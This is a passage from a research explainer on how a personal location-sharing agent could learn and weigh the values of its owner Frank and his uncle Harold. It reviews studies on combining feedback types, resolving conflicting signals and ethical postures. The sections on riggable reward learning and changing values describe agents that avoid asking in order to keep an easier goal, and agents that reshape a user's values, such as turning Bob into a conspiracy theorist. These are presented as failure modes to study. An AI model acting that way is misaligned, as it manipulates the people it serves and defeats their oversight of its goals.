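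Frank posts his location publicly, which he would do 80% of the time if he put recognition first and 30% if he put privacy first. The agent later makes a public post for him, and he disapproves, which he would do 20% of the time if he put recognition first and 60% if he put privacy first. Harold then complains about the agent's post, which he would do 70% of the time if he put privacy first and 10% if he did not.

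| What the agent sees | Probability that Frank puts recognition first | Probability that Harold puts privacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Frank posts publicly | 73% | 50% |
| Frank disapproves of the agent's public post | 47% | 50% |
| Harold complains | 47% | 87.5% |

In the first step, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and 0.40 is 73% of their sum. Multiplying these products by 0.2 and 0.6 in the second step gives 0.08 and 0.09, so recognition falls to 47%. For Harold, 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which gives 87.5%. The order of the signals doesn't change the result.

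The estimate for Frank has ended up close to where it started because two informative signals point in opposite directions, and the agent should not treat this as a lack of evidence. If the signals disagree because Frank wants different things from himself and from his agent, no weighting will remove the conflict, so the agent should keep both signals as well as the percentage.

Harold's complaint doesn't change the estimate for Frank because the agent began by treating the two rankings as unrelated. If it had instead started with a 60% chance that uncle and nephew agree about whether privacy comes first, Harold's complaint alone would have lowered the probability that Frank puts recognition first from 50% to 42.5%. That is reasonable if the 60% is right, but it would put Frank at a disadvantage if he differs from his family.

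### When one signal causes another

Multiplying the three likelihoods no longer works if Harold complained first and Frank heard him. If Frank puts recognition first, he might now disapprove of the post to avoid conflict, which raises the chance of his disapproval from, say, 20% to 50%. If he puts privacy first, he would probably have disapproved anyway, so the chance rises only from, say, 60% to 65%.

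The agent then needs the likelihood of the disapproval *given* the complaint:

$$P(\text{complaint, disapproval} \mid w, v) = P(\text{complaint} \mid v) \times P(\text{disapproval} \mid w, \text{complaint})$$

With these numbers, Frank's disapproval multiplies the odds of "privacy first" by 1.3 instead of 3, and the estimated probability that he puts recognition first is 67% instead of 47%. An agent that used the original likelihoods would count part of Harold's objection a second time, as if it came from Frank, and would wrongly conclude that Frank is more likely to put privacy first.

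Often the agent won't know whether Frank had heard. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that he had, it can average the likelihoods. The averages are 0.35 for recognition first and 0.625 for privacy first, which give an estimate of 60%. A phone could do better by checking whether Harold's message arrived before Frank's tap. But Frank may have foreseen his uncle's reaction without any message, or an unflattering photograph could have annoyed both of them separately.

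Jeon and colleagues identified another form of dependence, which arises when people can choose how to give feedback. Suppose the app lets Frank either narrow the audience of a post or delete it. If he deletes it, the agent learns that he did not want the post and that he preferred deleting it to narrowing its audience, so he probably did not want even Grace to see it. If the app had offered only deletion, he might have deleted the post when he just wanted a smaller audience.

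In a simulation testing this, a robot crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The simulated person could push the robot onto a different path or switch it off. In one layout, every push sent the robot through lava, so switching it off was the sensible choice. When the person chose carefully between the two kinds of feedback, a robot that also considered the kind they didn't use ruled out more reward functions and acted better in new layouts. However, when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed a careful choice did considerably worse. Frank might also choose without much care, for example by deleting a post just because the delete button is bigger.

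### How much to trust each signal

Each likelihood has its own β. The agent can't assume the βs are equal, because Frank probably thinks harder about his own posts than about giving a thumbs-up.

With one kind of signal and only two possible rankings at even odds, a wrong positive β makes the agent too confident or too cautious but doesn't change which ranking is ahead. With several kinds, the βs also determine how much of one signal it takes to outweigh another. Suppose Frank tells only Grace, and later gives a thumbs-up to a public post when he had expected the agent to tell his friends and Grace. With $\beta_{act}$ at 1, the agent is 82% sure that he puts privacy first if it sets $\beta_{app}$ at 0.5, but only 27% sure if it sets $\beta_{app}$ at 3. If Frank taps the thumbs-up on most things without reading them, the higher setting wrongly lets his approval outweigh his decision to tell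 only Grace.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how to set β for each kind of feedback. They gave a person a goal, such as avoiding cells of a certain colour, and collected the person's feedback on how to pursue it. Because they knew the goal, they could choose the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used that β to learn unknown goals.

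In simulations, fitting β to five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. When the simulated people made many mistakes, it worked much better than setting β to 1, a common default.

Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, their true values fit their choices at least as well as any others at any β, so a low β makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. But when they make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In Times Square, a privacy-first Frank tells everyone 9% of the time if β is 1 and 0.2% of the time if β is 3. An agent that wrongly assumes 3 will therefore accept much less plausible explanations before concluding that he made a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there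 is no good estimate.

They also simulated people with systematic biases that the learner did not model. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. If Frank posts publicly because he is sure a university will notice him, the agent needs to know about that belief, and adjusting β can't make up for not knowing it.

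Seven people then steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the system learned from their error-prone steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which they mostly got right. The benefit was especially large when the system also chose which kind of feedback to request. The study shows that the method can work with real people, but seven participants are too few to estimate precisely how much it helps.

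Calibrating a location agent this way would be awkward. Frank could pretend to care only about privacy for ten minutes, but he would probably concentrate harder than usual. The agent could better test how reliable his taps are by occasionally sending a request with an obvious right answer, like the dangerous command that Anthropic planted among its testers' permission requests. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a system could also estimate β from ordinary feedback by averaging over the goals the person might have.

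β is even harder to estimate for sanctions. To measure how reliably Harold's complaints reflect his values, the agent would need to know those values, and it can't ask him to sit through a calibration session because it doesn't work for him. It would also need a separate β for Grace, who may complain about different things for different reasons.

### Experiments that mix kinds of feedback

Combining different kinds of feedback sometimes helps a great deal, but the method matters. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and scores or comparisons for whole groups of similar situations. They tested these in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and driving tasks. They trained a separate model to predict reward from each kind, then averaged the six predictions.

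In one running task, the average did as well as the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than the typical single kind and sometimes did worse. The researchers also tried giving more weight to models with more certain predictions, but suspected that the certainty estimates were unreliable.

Their early trials on the running task suggest that one reason for the mixed results is that averaging gives a bad signal as much weight as a good one. Every pair that excluded corrections, the weakest signal on that task, performed better than either of its components alone. Adding corrections to larger mixtures lowered performance.

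Baur and colleagues learned one reward function from all the feedback at once, with a separate likelihood for each kind, as Jeon and colleagues had proposed. This avoided averaging separate models. The table gives their results as averages over ten runs. A score of 0 means acting at random, and 100 means doing as well as a program trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
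|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

The combined estimate was best or joint best in four tasks and never did badly. In the grid with a trap, it scored 95, while no single signal scored more than 78. Averaging separately learned reward functions scored only 47 there and 55 in the grid with a cliff. Separately learned functions can have different scales, so the values being averaged may not be comparable.

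But the combination also had more feedback to learn from, because it used all the feedback that the single-kind methods used separately. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of feedback, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the pendulum, pole and spacecraft tasks. In the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better than dividing the same amount of feedback among many kinds, though some pairs did very well.

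They also tested what happens when the learner is wrong about how noisy one kind of feedback is. In the cliff and sparse-reward grids, a learner that used only that kind kept between 10% and 79% of its usual score. A learner that used all four kinds kept at least 90% if it misjudged comparisons, ratings or stops, but 38% in one grid and 50% in the other if it overestimated how reliable the demonstrations were. Demonstrations are the nearest equivalent to Frank's own actions, so if an agent misjudges how deliberate his actions are, his other signals may not correct the error.

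Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used rankings to combine comparisons with good and bad demonstrations. Their method ranks good demonstrations above the agent's current behavior and bad ones below it. In four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, it beat the usual practice of learning from demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with comparisons. One advantage is that the agent keeps learning from the demonstrations throughout training, so it doesn't forget them while learning from comparisons.

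With the total amount of feedback held roughly constant, the best mixture depended on the task. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, good demonstrations plus comparisons worked best in a third, and the full mixture worked best in the fourth.

Brown and colleagues also sketched a way to include approval, by ranking everything the person praised above everything they punished. The agent would then not have to guess what Frank expected. But they have not tested it, and the ranking would contradict itself if he praised a post to friends one month and punished the same kind of post the next because his standards had risen.

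These experiments used simulated feedback, all of it about a single set of goals. Although a stop resembles a sanction, the person who issues it has the same goals as the agent's principal. None of these systems learns from all three signals that Murukannaiah and colleagues listed.

Hsiung and colleagues come close to combining two of the three signals, since their agent learned from instructions and from approval or disapproval. The agent tended to break fewer rules when it received more instructions and to reach its goal more often when it received more approval signals. They cite earlier work in which most people who trained an agent for a medical setting chose both. But the instructions and reactions came from the same simulated teacher, and Hsiung and colleagues left disagreement between people for future work.

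### Which signal to seek next

An agent can also choose what to observe or ask. Jeon and colleagues proposed picking the kind of feedback with the highest *expected information gain*, which measures how much the agent expects its uncertainty to shrink. For a kind of feedback with options $C$, and possible rankings $r$, it is

$$\sum_{c \in C} \sum_{r} P(r)\, P(c \mid r) \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}$$

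The result is in bits, and one bit would be enough to settle a question that started at even odds. With the illustrative likelihoods from the example, and even odds again on each ranking:

| What the agent observes | Expected gain about Frank | Expected gain about Harold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Frank posts publicly | 0.19 bits | 0 |
| Whether Frank disapproves of a public post | 0.12 bits | 0 |
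| The same, after Frank has heard Harold complain | 0.02 bits | 0 |
| Whether Harold complains about a public post | 0 | 0.30 bits |

So the agent should get Frank's reaction before Harold's complaint reaches him. If it waits, it loses most of what it could have learned.

In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best to request early on, and comparisons were better later for settling details. Other researchers had already adopted that order as a rule of thumb. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on how reliable the person is. Even with the same β for both, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low. An error-prone person who can do anything will often do something uninformative, whereas the agent can design a comparison in which either answer is useful. If Frank is distracted, the agent should ask "friends or Grace alone?"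 rather than wait to see what he does.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback from people who make no mistakes. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration shows that a course of action is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they can also rank two options that the person would never choose. For example, a single question could settle whether Frank prefers telling friends to telling everyone, even if he always tells Grace alone.

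They also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a reward function ambiguous when feedback in a second environment would narrow it down. The agent therefore has to choose where to learn as well as how. In their tests, a teacher selected informative environments and then informative feedback within them. Programs taught this way made almost no serious errors in new environments, while programs that received the same amount of feedback at random did noticeably worse. These results show what well-chosen feedback can achieve, but the teacher already knew the true reward function, and a location agent would have to choose without knowing Frank's values.

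Randomly timed questions can even be less useful than complaints. In one of their environments, which contained lava, stops were more informative than random comparisons. People pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, whereas most random pairs of routes hardly differed in how much lava they touched. People likewise tend to complain when something they care about is at stake, so a few complaints from Harold could reveal more than many routine questions.

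But the agent should not provoke complaints to get that information. Jeon and colleagues note that the calculation can easily include the burden of obtaining feedback, though they mean things like the person's time. With a sanction, the main burden falls on Harold, whom the agent would have to expose. This counts against watching him react to a public post, even though that option has the highest expected gain in the table.

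## When the principal's own signals disagree

Frank posts his location publicly, then gives a thumbs-down when his agent makes a public post for him. In the earlier calculation, these two signals nearly cancelled out. But the agent has learned from the conflict that its model of Frank is missing something, and its next step should depend on what is missing.

### Why Frank might object to what he does himself

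One of the two signals may be a mistake. Frank may have posted publicly by accident, or given in to a temptation he would rather resist. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to eat healthily and failing, or she may only say "toast" to impress her friends.

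Frank's later behavior helps to tell a slip from a temptation. He will usually delete an accidental post once he notices it, and seldom repeat it. A temptation comes back, perhaps whenever he has just won something. If he accepts an offer to hold his public posts for an hour so that he can reconsider, that is good evidence of weak will, because someone content with his posts has little reason to delay them.

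The agent may also have missed a difference between the two situations. Perhaps Frank posted from the Olympiad, while the agent posted when he was out with Harold. If the conflict disappears once the agent sorts the posts by where Frank was or who he was with, context probably explains it. With only a handful of posts, though, some feature will separate the ones he liked from the rest just by chance, so the agent should check that the feature also predicts his next few reactions.

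Or Frank may hold his agent to a different standard from himself. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* that people tended to want a car to drive significantly more defensively than they drove themselves. Most participants in a simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), likewise preferred a passive automated style to a copy of their own. Frank's standard for his agent may also depend on the type of task. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) lists privacy and safety risk among the features of an in-car function that influence how much autonomy people want it to have.

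To test for a separate standard, the agent can draft a public post and let Frank decide whether to send it. If he sends it, he probably objected to the agent acting without him, although he may be approving out of habit.

But the people in Basu and colleagues' study preferred the style they *thought* was their own. They may have had a single standard and not noticed that they fell short of it. Frank might similarly believe that he rarely posts publicly. If he looks through his old posts and dislikes them as much as the agent's, he has misjudged his habits and doesn't have a separate standard for the agent.

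If Frank has changed his mind, his public posts will mostly be older than his thumbs-down, and his own recent posts will have smaller audiences too. People can also become less cautious. The simulator study suggests that they may accept more aggressive automated driving as they come to trust it.

Finally, the signals may only seem to conflict because the agent has misread one of them. Frank may have posted to everyone because the app preselects that setting, or he may have disliked the agent's photograph rather than its choice of audience. To check the first possibility, the agent could change the preselected audience for a week. If the audience of Frank's own posts changes with it, those posts were never good evidence of his ranking. Liscio and colleagues also distinguish the system's mistakes from real conflicts between a person's choices and stated reasons, and propose inviting people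 with real conflicts to reconsider.

### Rules for settling the conflict

If Frank has a separate standard for his agent, the agent doesn't need to reconcile his conflicting signals. It should keep two rankings, one to predict what he will do and the other to decide what to do for him. The other explanations for the disagreement call for different rules.

**Trusting actions** works best when Frank acted deliberately and had something to lose, but tapped thumbs-down carelessly. It fails for Alice if she is trying to give up cake, since an agent that trusts her actions will keep buying it.

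**Trust considered judgement.** The philosophical case for this rule draws on the distinction in Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) between valuing a thing and merely believing that it is valuable. Someone who values privacy normally believes it is valuable, but is also prone to emotions about it, feels that those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. If Frank never thinks about privacy when he chooses an audience, he probably doesn't value it in this sense, even if he says he does.

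Scheffler's account only partly supports the priority that Liscio and colleagues gave to stated reasons. Deliberation is just one part of valuing, and Frank's annoyance at the agent's post is evidence of another. In the 3:AM interview *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler also describes the reasons as *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts for something but others can outweigh it. Frank can therefore take privacy into account and still post publicly on a day when recognition matters more to him, so evidence that he values privacy doesn't show where he ranks it.

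The rule works best when Frank has had time to think and explains what he wants. It fails when people sincerely misdescribe themselves, as the drivers did, or say what will impress their friends. A quick thumbs-down hardly counts as considered judgement.

**Trusting the latest signal** is right if Frank has changed his mind, for example because a stranger who had seen his post turned up at the Olympiad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A user with health problems tells an AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always follows the latest signal, the first instruction was pointless.

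Averaging works when both signals are noisy measurements of one stable preference. Otherwise it can produce an action that neither signal supports. Suppose an agent can share Frank's location in three ways. A public post scores 1 for recognition and 0 for privacy, telling only Grace scores 0 for recognition and 1 for privacy, and telling a group of friends that doesn't include Grace scores 0.6 on both. The agent posts publicly if it considers only recognition and tells Grace if it considers only privacy. In both cases, Grace learns where Frank is. If the agent gives both values equal weight, it tells the friends, and Grace doesn't find out.

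**Staying uncertain and acting cautiously** is best when a mistake would be hard to undo. Frank can widen the audience of a post later, but he can't make strangers forget where he was. However, caution can cause delay, and the Olympiad may be over before the agent is sure. Doing nothing can itself be harmful, for instance if Grace is waiting for her message.

An agent that gets conflicting signals can ask the person what they want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for an owner who has asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 and a one-hour flight for $9. Any of the four could be the right one, so the assistant should ask before it books. Asking works less well when the person doesn't know the answer or has already been asked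 many questions that day. It also gives the agent some control over the answer, since it decides when and how to ask.

### Why multiplying can give false confidence

To act cautiously, the agent needs an estimate that reflects the conflict, and multiplying likelihoods may not give it one. Suppose Frank's posts suggest he puts a weight of 0 on privacy, while his approval suggests 10. The agent treats each figure as the true weight plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If it had no view beforehand, multiplying the likelihoods gives a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

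The curve would be just as narrow if both signals had suggested 5. The agent is now more than 99% sure that the weight is between 3 and 7, a range neither signal suggested. If one signal was misleading, the true weight is probably near 0 or 10, and the agent has practically ruled out both.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that when two sources conflict because the model of one is wrong, every hypothesis makes at least one source very improbable. Once the agent rescales these tiny probabilities, the least bad explanation can look like a good one.

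Their alternative is called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It starts with two reward functions, such as one learned from Frank's posts and one learned from his approval, and works as follows:

1. Pick a random share, say 30%.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which about 30% comes from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would produce this mixture.
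4. Repeat with other shares, and keep all the resulting reward functions as possibilities.

An agent that follows any of these reward functions will do at least as well, judged by the person's true values, as it would by following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee assumes that the agent acts according to the exponential model the method uses. If both originals lead to the same behaviour in some respect, all the new reward functions lead to that behaviour too, so Grace would still get her message.

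But each source may be right about a different value. Frank's posts might reveal how much he cares about recognition, while his approval reveals how much he cares about security. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for this by constructing every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, then mixing the behaviour they produce. It is more likely to include Frank's actual values among the candidates, but it rules out fewer alternatives.

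The researchers compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen, running each five times. The agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but couldn't reverse any step. It tried to avoid actions that would stop it from satisfying a reward function that might still be right.

In one test, one source rewarded only toast and the other gave a smaller reward only for cake. The best plan was to make dough and then stop. Adding the two reward functions always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF followed the larger reward least often, although they sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. When both sources favoured cake, every method made cake except the bell-curve method, which still assigned a substantial probability to cake being bad.

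In another test, one source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. MIRD made dough, which used up the flour needed for pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, in case each source had exaggerated its favourite. The researchers counted dough as correct when testing whether a method used what the sources agreed on, and keeping the flour as correct when testing whether it guarded against errors in both, so no method could pass both tests.

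For Frank's agent, the equivalent of making dough is to send Grace her message and draft a public post without publishing it. The experiments didn't involve real people or test how well the methods choose questions, so they don't show how the agent should resolve the conflict after that.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

Suppose Frank approves of public posts just after his friends congratulate him, but disapproves of such posts once Harold complains. An agent that knows this can get either answer by choosing when to ask.

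*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when a learning process is safe from this kind of steering. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker would earn the child 10 points under the banker's goal, while becoming a doctor would earn only 1 under the doctor's. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

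They call a process *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which goal it will learn. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $h$ a complete history of what it did and saw, and $e(h)$ the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after that history. The sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must then be the same for every policy, and must stay so from any point in the history onwards. If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the child's process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives the same odds.

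Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal. White is equally likely to be the side it should help whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has a reason to reverse the goal, because it would then have to lose, which is much easier than winning.

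The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that the correct reward function $R$ depends only on facts about the world, $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact. The Bayesian estimates for Frank also meet it if his values are fixed and the agent allows for how its own behaviour affected his signals. For example, the agent gains nothing from flattering him if it discounts the approval that flattery produces.

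In simulations, one agent with a riggable process avoided asking the parents when both would say "doctor". Without an answer, it treated both goals as equally likely, so it went for the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent that expects a thumbs-down could avoid asking Frank for the same reason.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn what the person would have said if it had followed a fixed default policy. Frank's agent might estimate how he would have reacted if it had always asked him before anyone else commented. It would then gain nothing by waiting for his friends' congratulations. In the simulations, agents using this remedy did at least as well as the standard ones, but the researchers scored all the agents by what the person would have said under the default policy, which favoured the remedy. A real agent would also have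 to estimate that answer, since the person never gave it.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Someone therefore has to specify much of the process in advance, when they know least about what might go wrong.

### Whose values count when they change

The agent may also change what Frank values. If it keeps posting publicly and strangers keep praising him, he may come to care more about recognition. His later approval would be sincere, but even an accurate estimate of his values at that point wouldn't show whether the agent had served him well.

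Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which the person's reward function can change and the agent can affect how it changes. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He loses 100 points when he sees the first one, but seeing it changes him so that he gains 100 points from each later one. Over three or more steps, an agent that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would want the agent never to do this, while the new Bob would want it always to.

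They compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count. Applied to Frank, they are:

| Whose values judge the agent's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Frank's at each moment | The agent may gain by making him easier to please |
| Frank's at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Frank's at the start | The agent may hold him to values he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have developed without the agent | It can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
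| Frank's at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| Frank's now, ignoring the future | The agent is less capable, and can still influence him |
| Those of one version of Frank that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Those of every version he could become, all of whom must prefer the result to the agent doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

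Judging by a person's original values doesn't always prevent manipulation, though it seems to protect Frank. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

All eight answers either risk unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious, and the paper doesn't propose an alternative. Its simple examples assume that the agent knows exactly how the person's values change, which real agents would also have to learn. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises may be possible, since people help each other without a theory of whose values count.

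They define influence as a difference from how the person's values would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Frank's agent could look for such a difference by never posting about certain parts of his life, such as his music. If he becomes keener on publicity only for the parts the agent posts about, the agent has probably influenced him. The comparison would be rough, because praise for one kind of post can affect how he feels about other kinds.

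### Prompting the person to reflect

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose treating lasting conflict as a reason for the person to think again. The team includes three of the four researchers behind the 2020 proposal. The paper mainly covers conflicts between people's values and their group's norms, but it also covers people acting against their own values, such as someone who gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it.

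They treat a single departure from a norm as possible noise and a pattern of departures as a sign of misalignment. If an agent repeatedly finds no course of action that satisfies both its principal's values and the norms, it should start what they call *value reflection* and question the principal if necessary. The principal might then reorder their values, change how strongly they prefer one to another, or notice a preference they already had. The group could also revise its norms.

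Frank's agent might notice that he wants recognition for every trip, while his family's rule forbids public posts whenever Harold is there. After several such trips, the agent could show Frank the conflict and ask what matters most to him. He might decide that he cares less about public attention than he thought, or ask Harold to make an exception for competitions.

The proposal is an untested research agenda. Ajmeri and colleagues don't say how many conflicts should trigger reflection or how the agent should conduct it. Prompting someone to reflect also influences them. If the agent shows Frank only the posts that upset Harold, he will probably reach a different conclusion than if it also shows him the ones that made him proud.

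## Acting for one principal among several

Suppose Frank thinks it over and decides that recognition comes first, even when he is out with family. His agent now knows what he wants but still has to decide whether to post publicly while Harold is standing next to Frank.

The agent can learn from Harold's complaints how highly he ranks privacy, but however many he makes, it can't learn from them how much his privacy should count when it acts for Frank. Even if the agent were certain that Harold hates having his location shared, its designers could have built it to ignore him.

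A designer can easily answer the second question by accident. If an agent counts a thumbs-up from Frank as +1 and a complaint from Harold as −1, and maximises the sum, whoever reacts more often gets more influence, which probably nobody intended.

### One estimate per person

Suppose Frank approves of ten public posts and Harold objects to three of them. An agent that merges their reactions into one score gets +7 and keeps posting. It can't tell from that score whether Harold objected only three times because he minds only a little or because he was there for only three posts. It also can't set his objections aside once he has gone home. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each person can do both.

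One of the first agents to learn from many people at once kept separate estimates for each person. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes this program, which ran in the "Living Room" of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, usually with five to twenty users present. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, bringing up sports, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command. It also counted gestures that users already made to each other, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker feedback. Between May and October 2000, it took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

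Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues wanted the program to treat a user's identity as important from the start instead of having to learn this. Separate policies also kept each learning problem small, so users could see their training take effect before they lost interest. The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback and didn't want them to dominate.

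One enthusiast, called User M, gave Cobot feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total, while 218 users each gave it 20 times or fewer. Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M. It started many more roll calls when M was present and went back to a more even mix of actions when M left.

But estimating each user's preferences separately only partly limited M's influence. Cobot learned almost no preferences for most users, so the policies it learned for them were close to random. If it had given equal weight to M and four such users, it would have started a roll call about 38% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. Anyone who rarely reacts has little influence on this kind of mixture, even if they care a lot.

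A person could also be silent because they were satisfied. M gave less feedback as Cobot learned what M liked, so the average reward fell over the five months even though Cobot was learning successfully. An agent that judged itself by its average reward would have concluded that it was getting worse.

The main argument for merging is that data are scarce. If most people in a group want the same thing, pooling their reactions gives the agent a usable estimate long before it has enough data from any one person. Grouping similar people is a compromise between one estimate for everybody and one for each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one value grounding for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group.

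The method learns from comparisons, not sanctions. Each person sees pairs of trajectories and states which one better serves each value and which one they prefer overall. The program then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their preferences and adjusting the grounding and the weights to fit the new groups. As it learns to act, it collects people's feedback on the new behaviour it produces.

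Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, and the method found four or five groups. Predictions of a person's preferences based on their group were correct about 97% of the time. The other had 28 people with 14 sets of weights, who compared the behaviour of a car on achievement, safety and comfort. The method found only four to six groups there, and its predictions were correct 91% of the time. It also had trouble learning comfort, matching people's judgements of which drive was more comfortable in only 75% of comparisons.

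A group would give Frank's agent a starting estimate of the values of a cousin it has just met. The agent should then let the cousin's own reactions override that estimate, or it will repeat the earlier mistake of assuming that a dissenter shares the family's values. Placing the cousin in a group is hard, since the simulated people each supplied at least a hundred overall comparisons, plus a hundred for each value. The method also produces one policy per group, so if Frank and Harold are in different groups, it doesn't determine which policy the agent should follow when they are together.

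### Ethical postures

That choice requires an *ethical posture*, a rule for weighing the values of an agent's principal against those of others. Murukannaiah and colleagues wanted agents' postures to be stated so that the systems in which the agents act could respect those postures.

The simplest policy is for the agent to serve only its own principal. Frank chose the agent and can switch it off, and it has far more information about him than about anyone else. If Harold has an agent too, each agent could represent its own principal, as lawyers do. But Harold may not have one, and an agent serving only a nurse could completely overlook a patient's interests.

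An agent could instead maximise the total benefit to everyone affected, including Harold. But thirty classmates would each slightly enjoy seeing the post, and their combined enjoyment could outweigh a serious harm to him.

Protecting the worst-off person prevents this. Ajmeri and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *maximin* principle is to make the worst outcome for anyone as good as possible. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single post extends it. The principle also gives a lot of power to whoever seems to suffer most. If Harold would be slightly worse off than anyone else, his preference decides the matter, however much the others would gain from a different choice.

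### Elessar's compromise

*Elessar*, the method that introduced Frank and Harold, combines the total with protection against the worst loss. It adapts VIKOR, a technique for choosing between options that score differently on several criteria, and treats each value of each person as a separate criterion.

Let $f_{v,a}$ be how far action $a$ promotes value $v$, and let $w_v$ be the weight on that value. $f^*_v$ and $f^-_v$ are the best and worst scores that any available action achieves on it. The loss on a value is how far the action falls short of the best score, as a share of the range, multiplied by the weight. *S* adds up all the losses, and *R* is the largest single one:

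$$S_a = \sum_v w_v\,\frac{f^*_v - f_{v,a}}{f^*_v - f^-_v} \qquad\qquad R_a = \max_v\; w_v\,\frac{f^*_v - f_{v,a}}{f^*_v - f^-_v}$$

Values on which all the actions score the same contribute nothing. The two measures are then rescaled and averaged:

$$Q_a = k\,\frac{S_a - S^*}{S^- - S^*} + (1-k)\,\frac{R_a - R^*}{R^- - R^*}$$

The star marks the lowest value among the actions, and the minus sign marks the highest. A lower *Q* is better. *k* sets the weight of the total relative to the largest loss, and is 0.5 in the example.

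In Times Square, only four of the eight criteria differ between the options:

| | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Grace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
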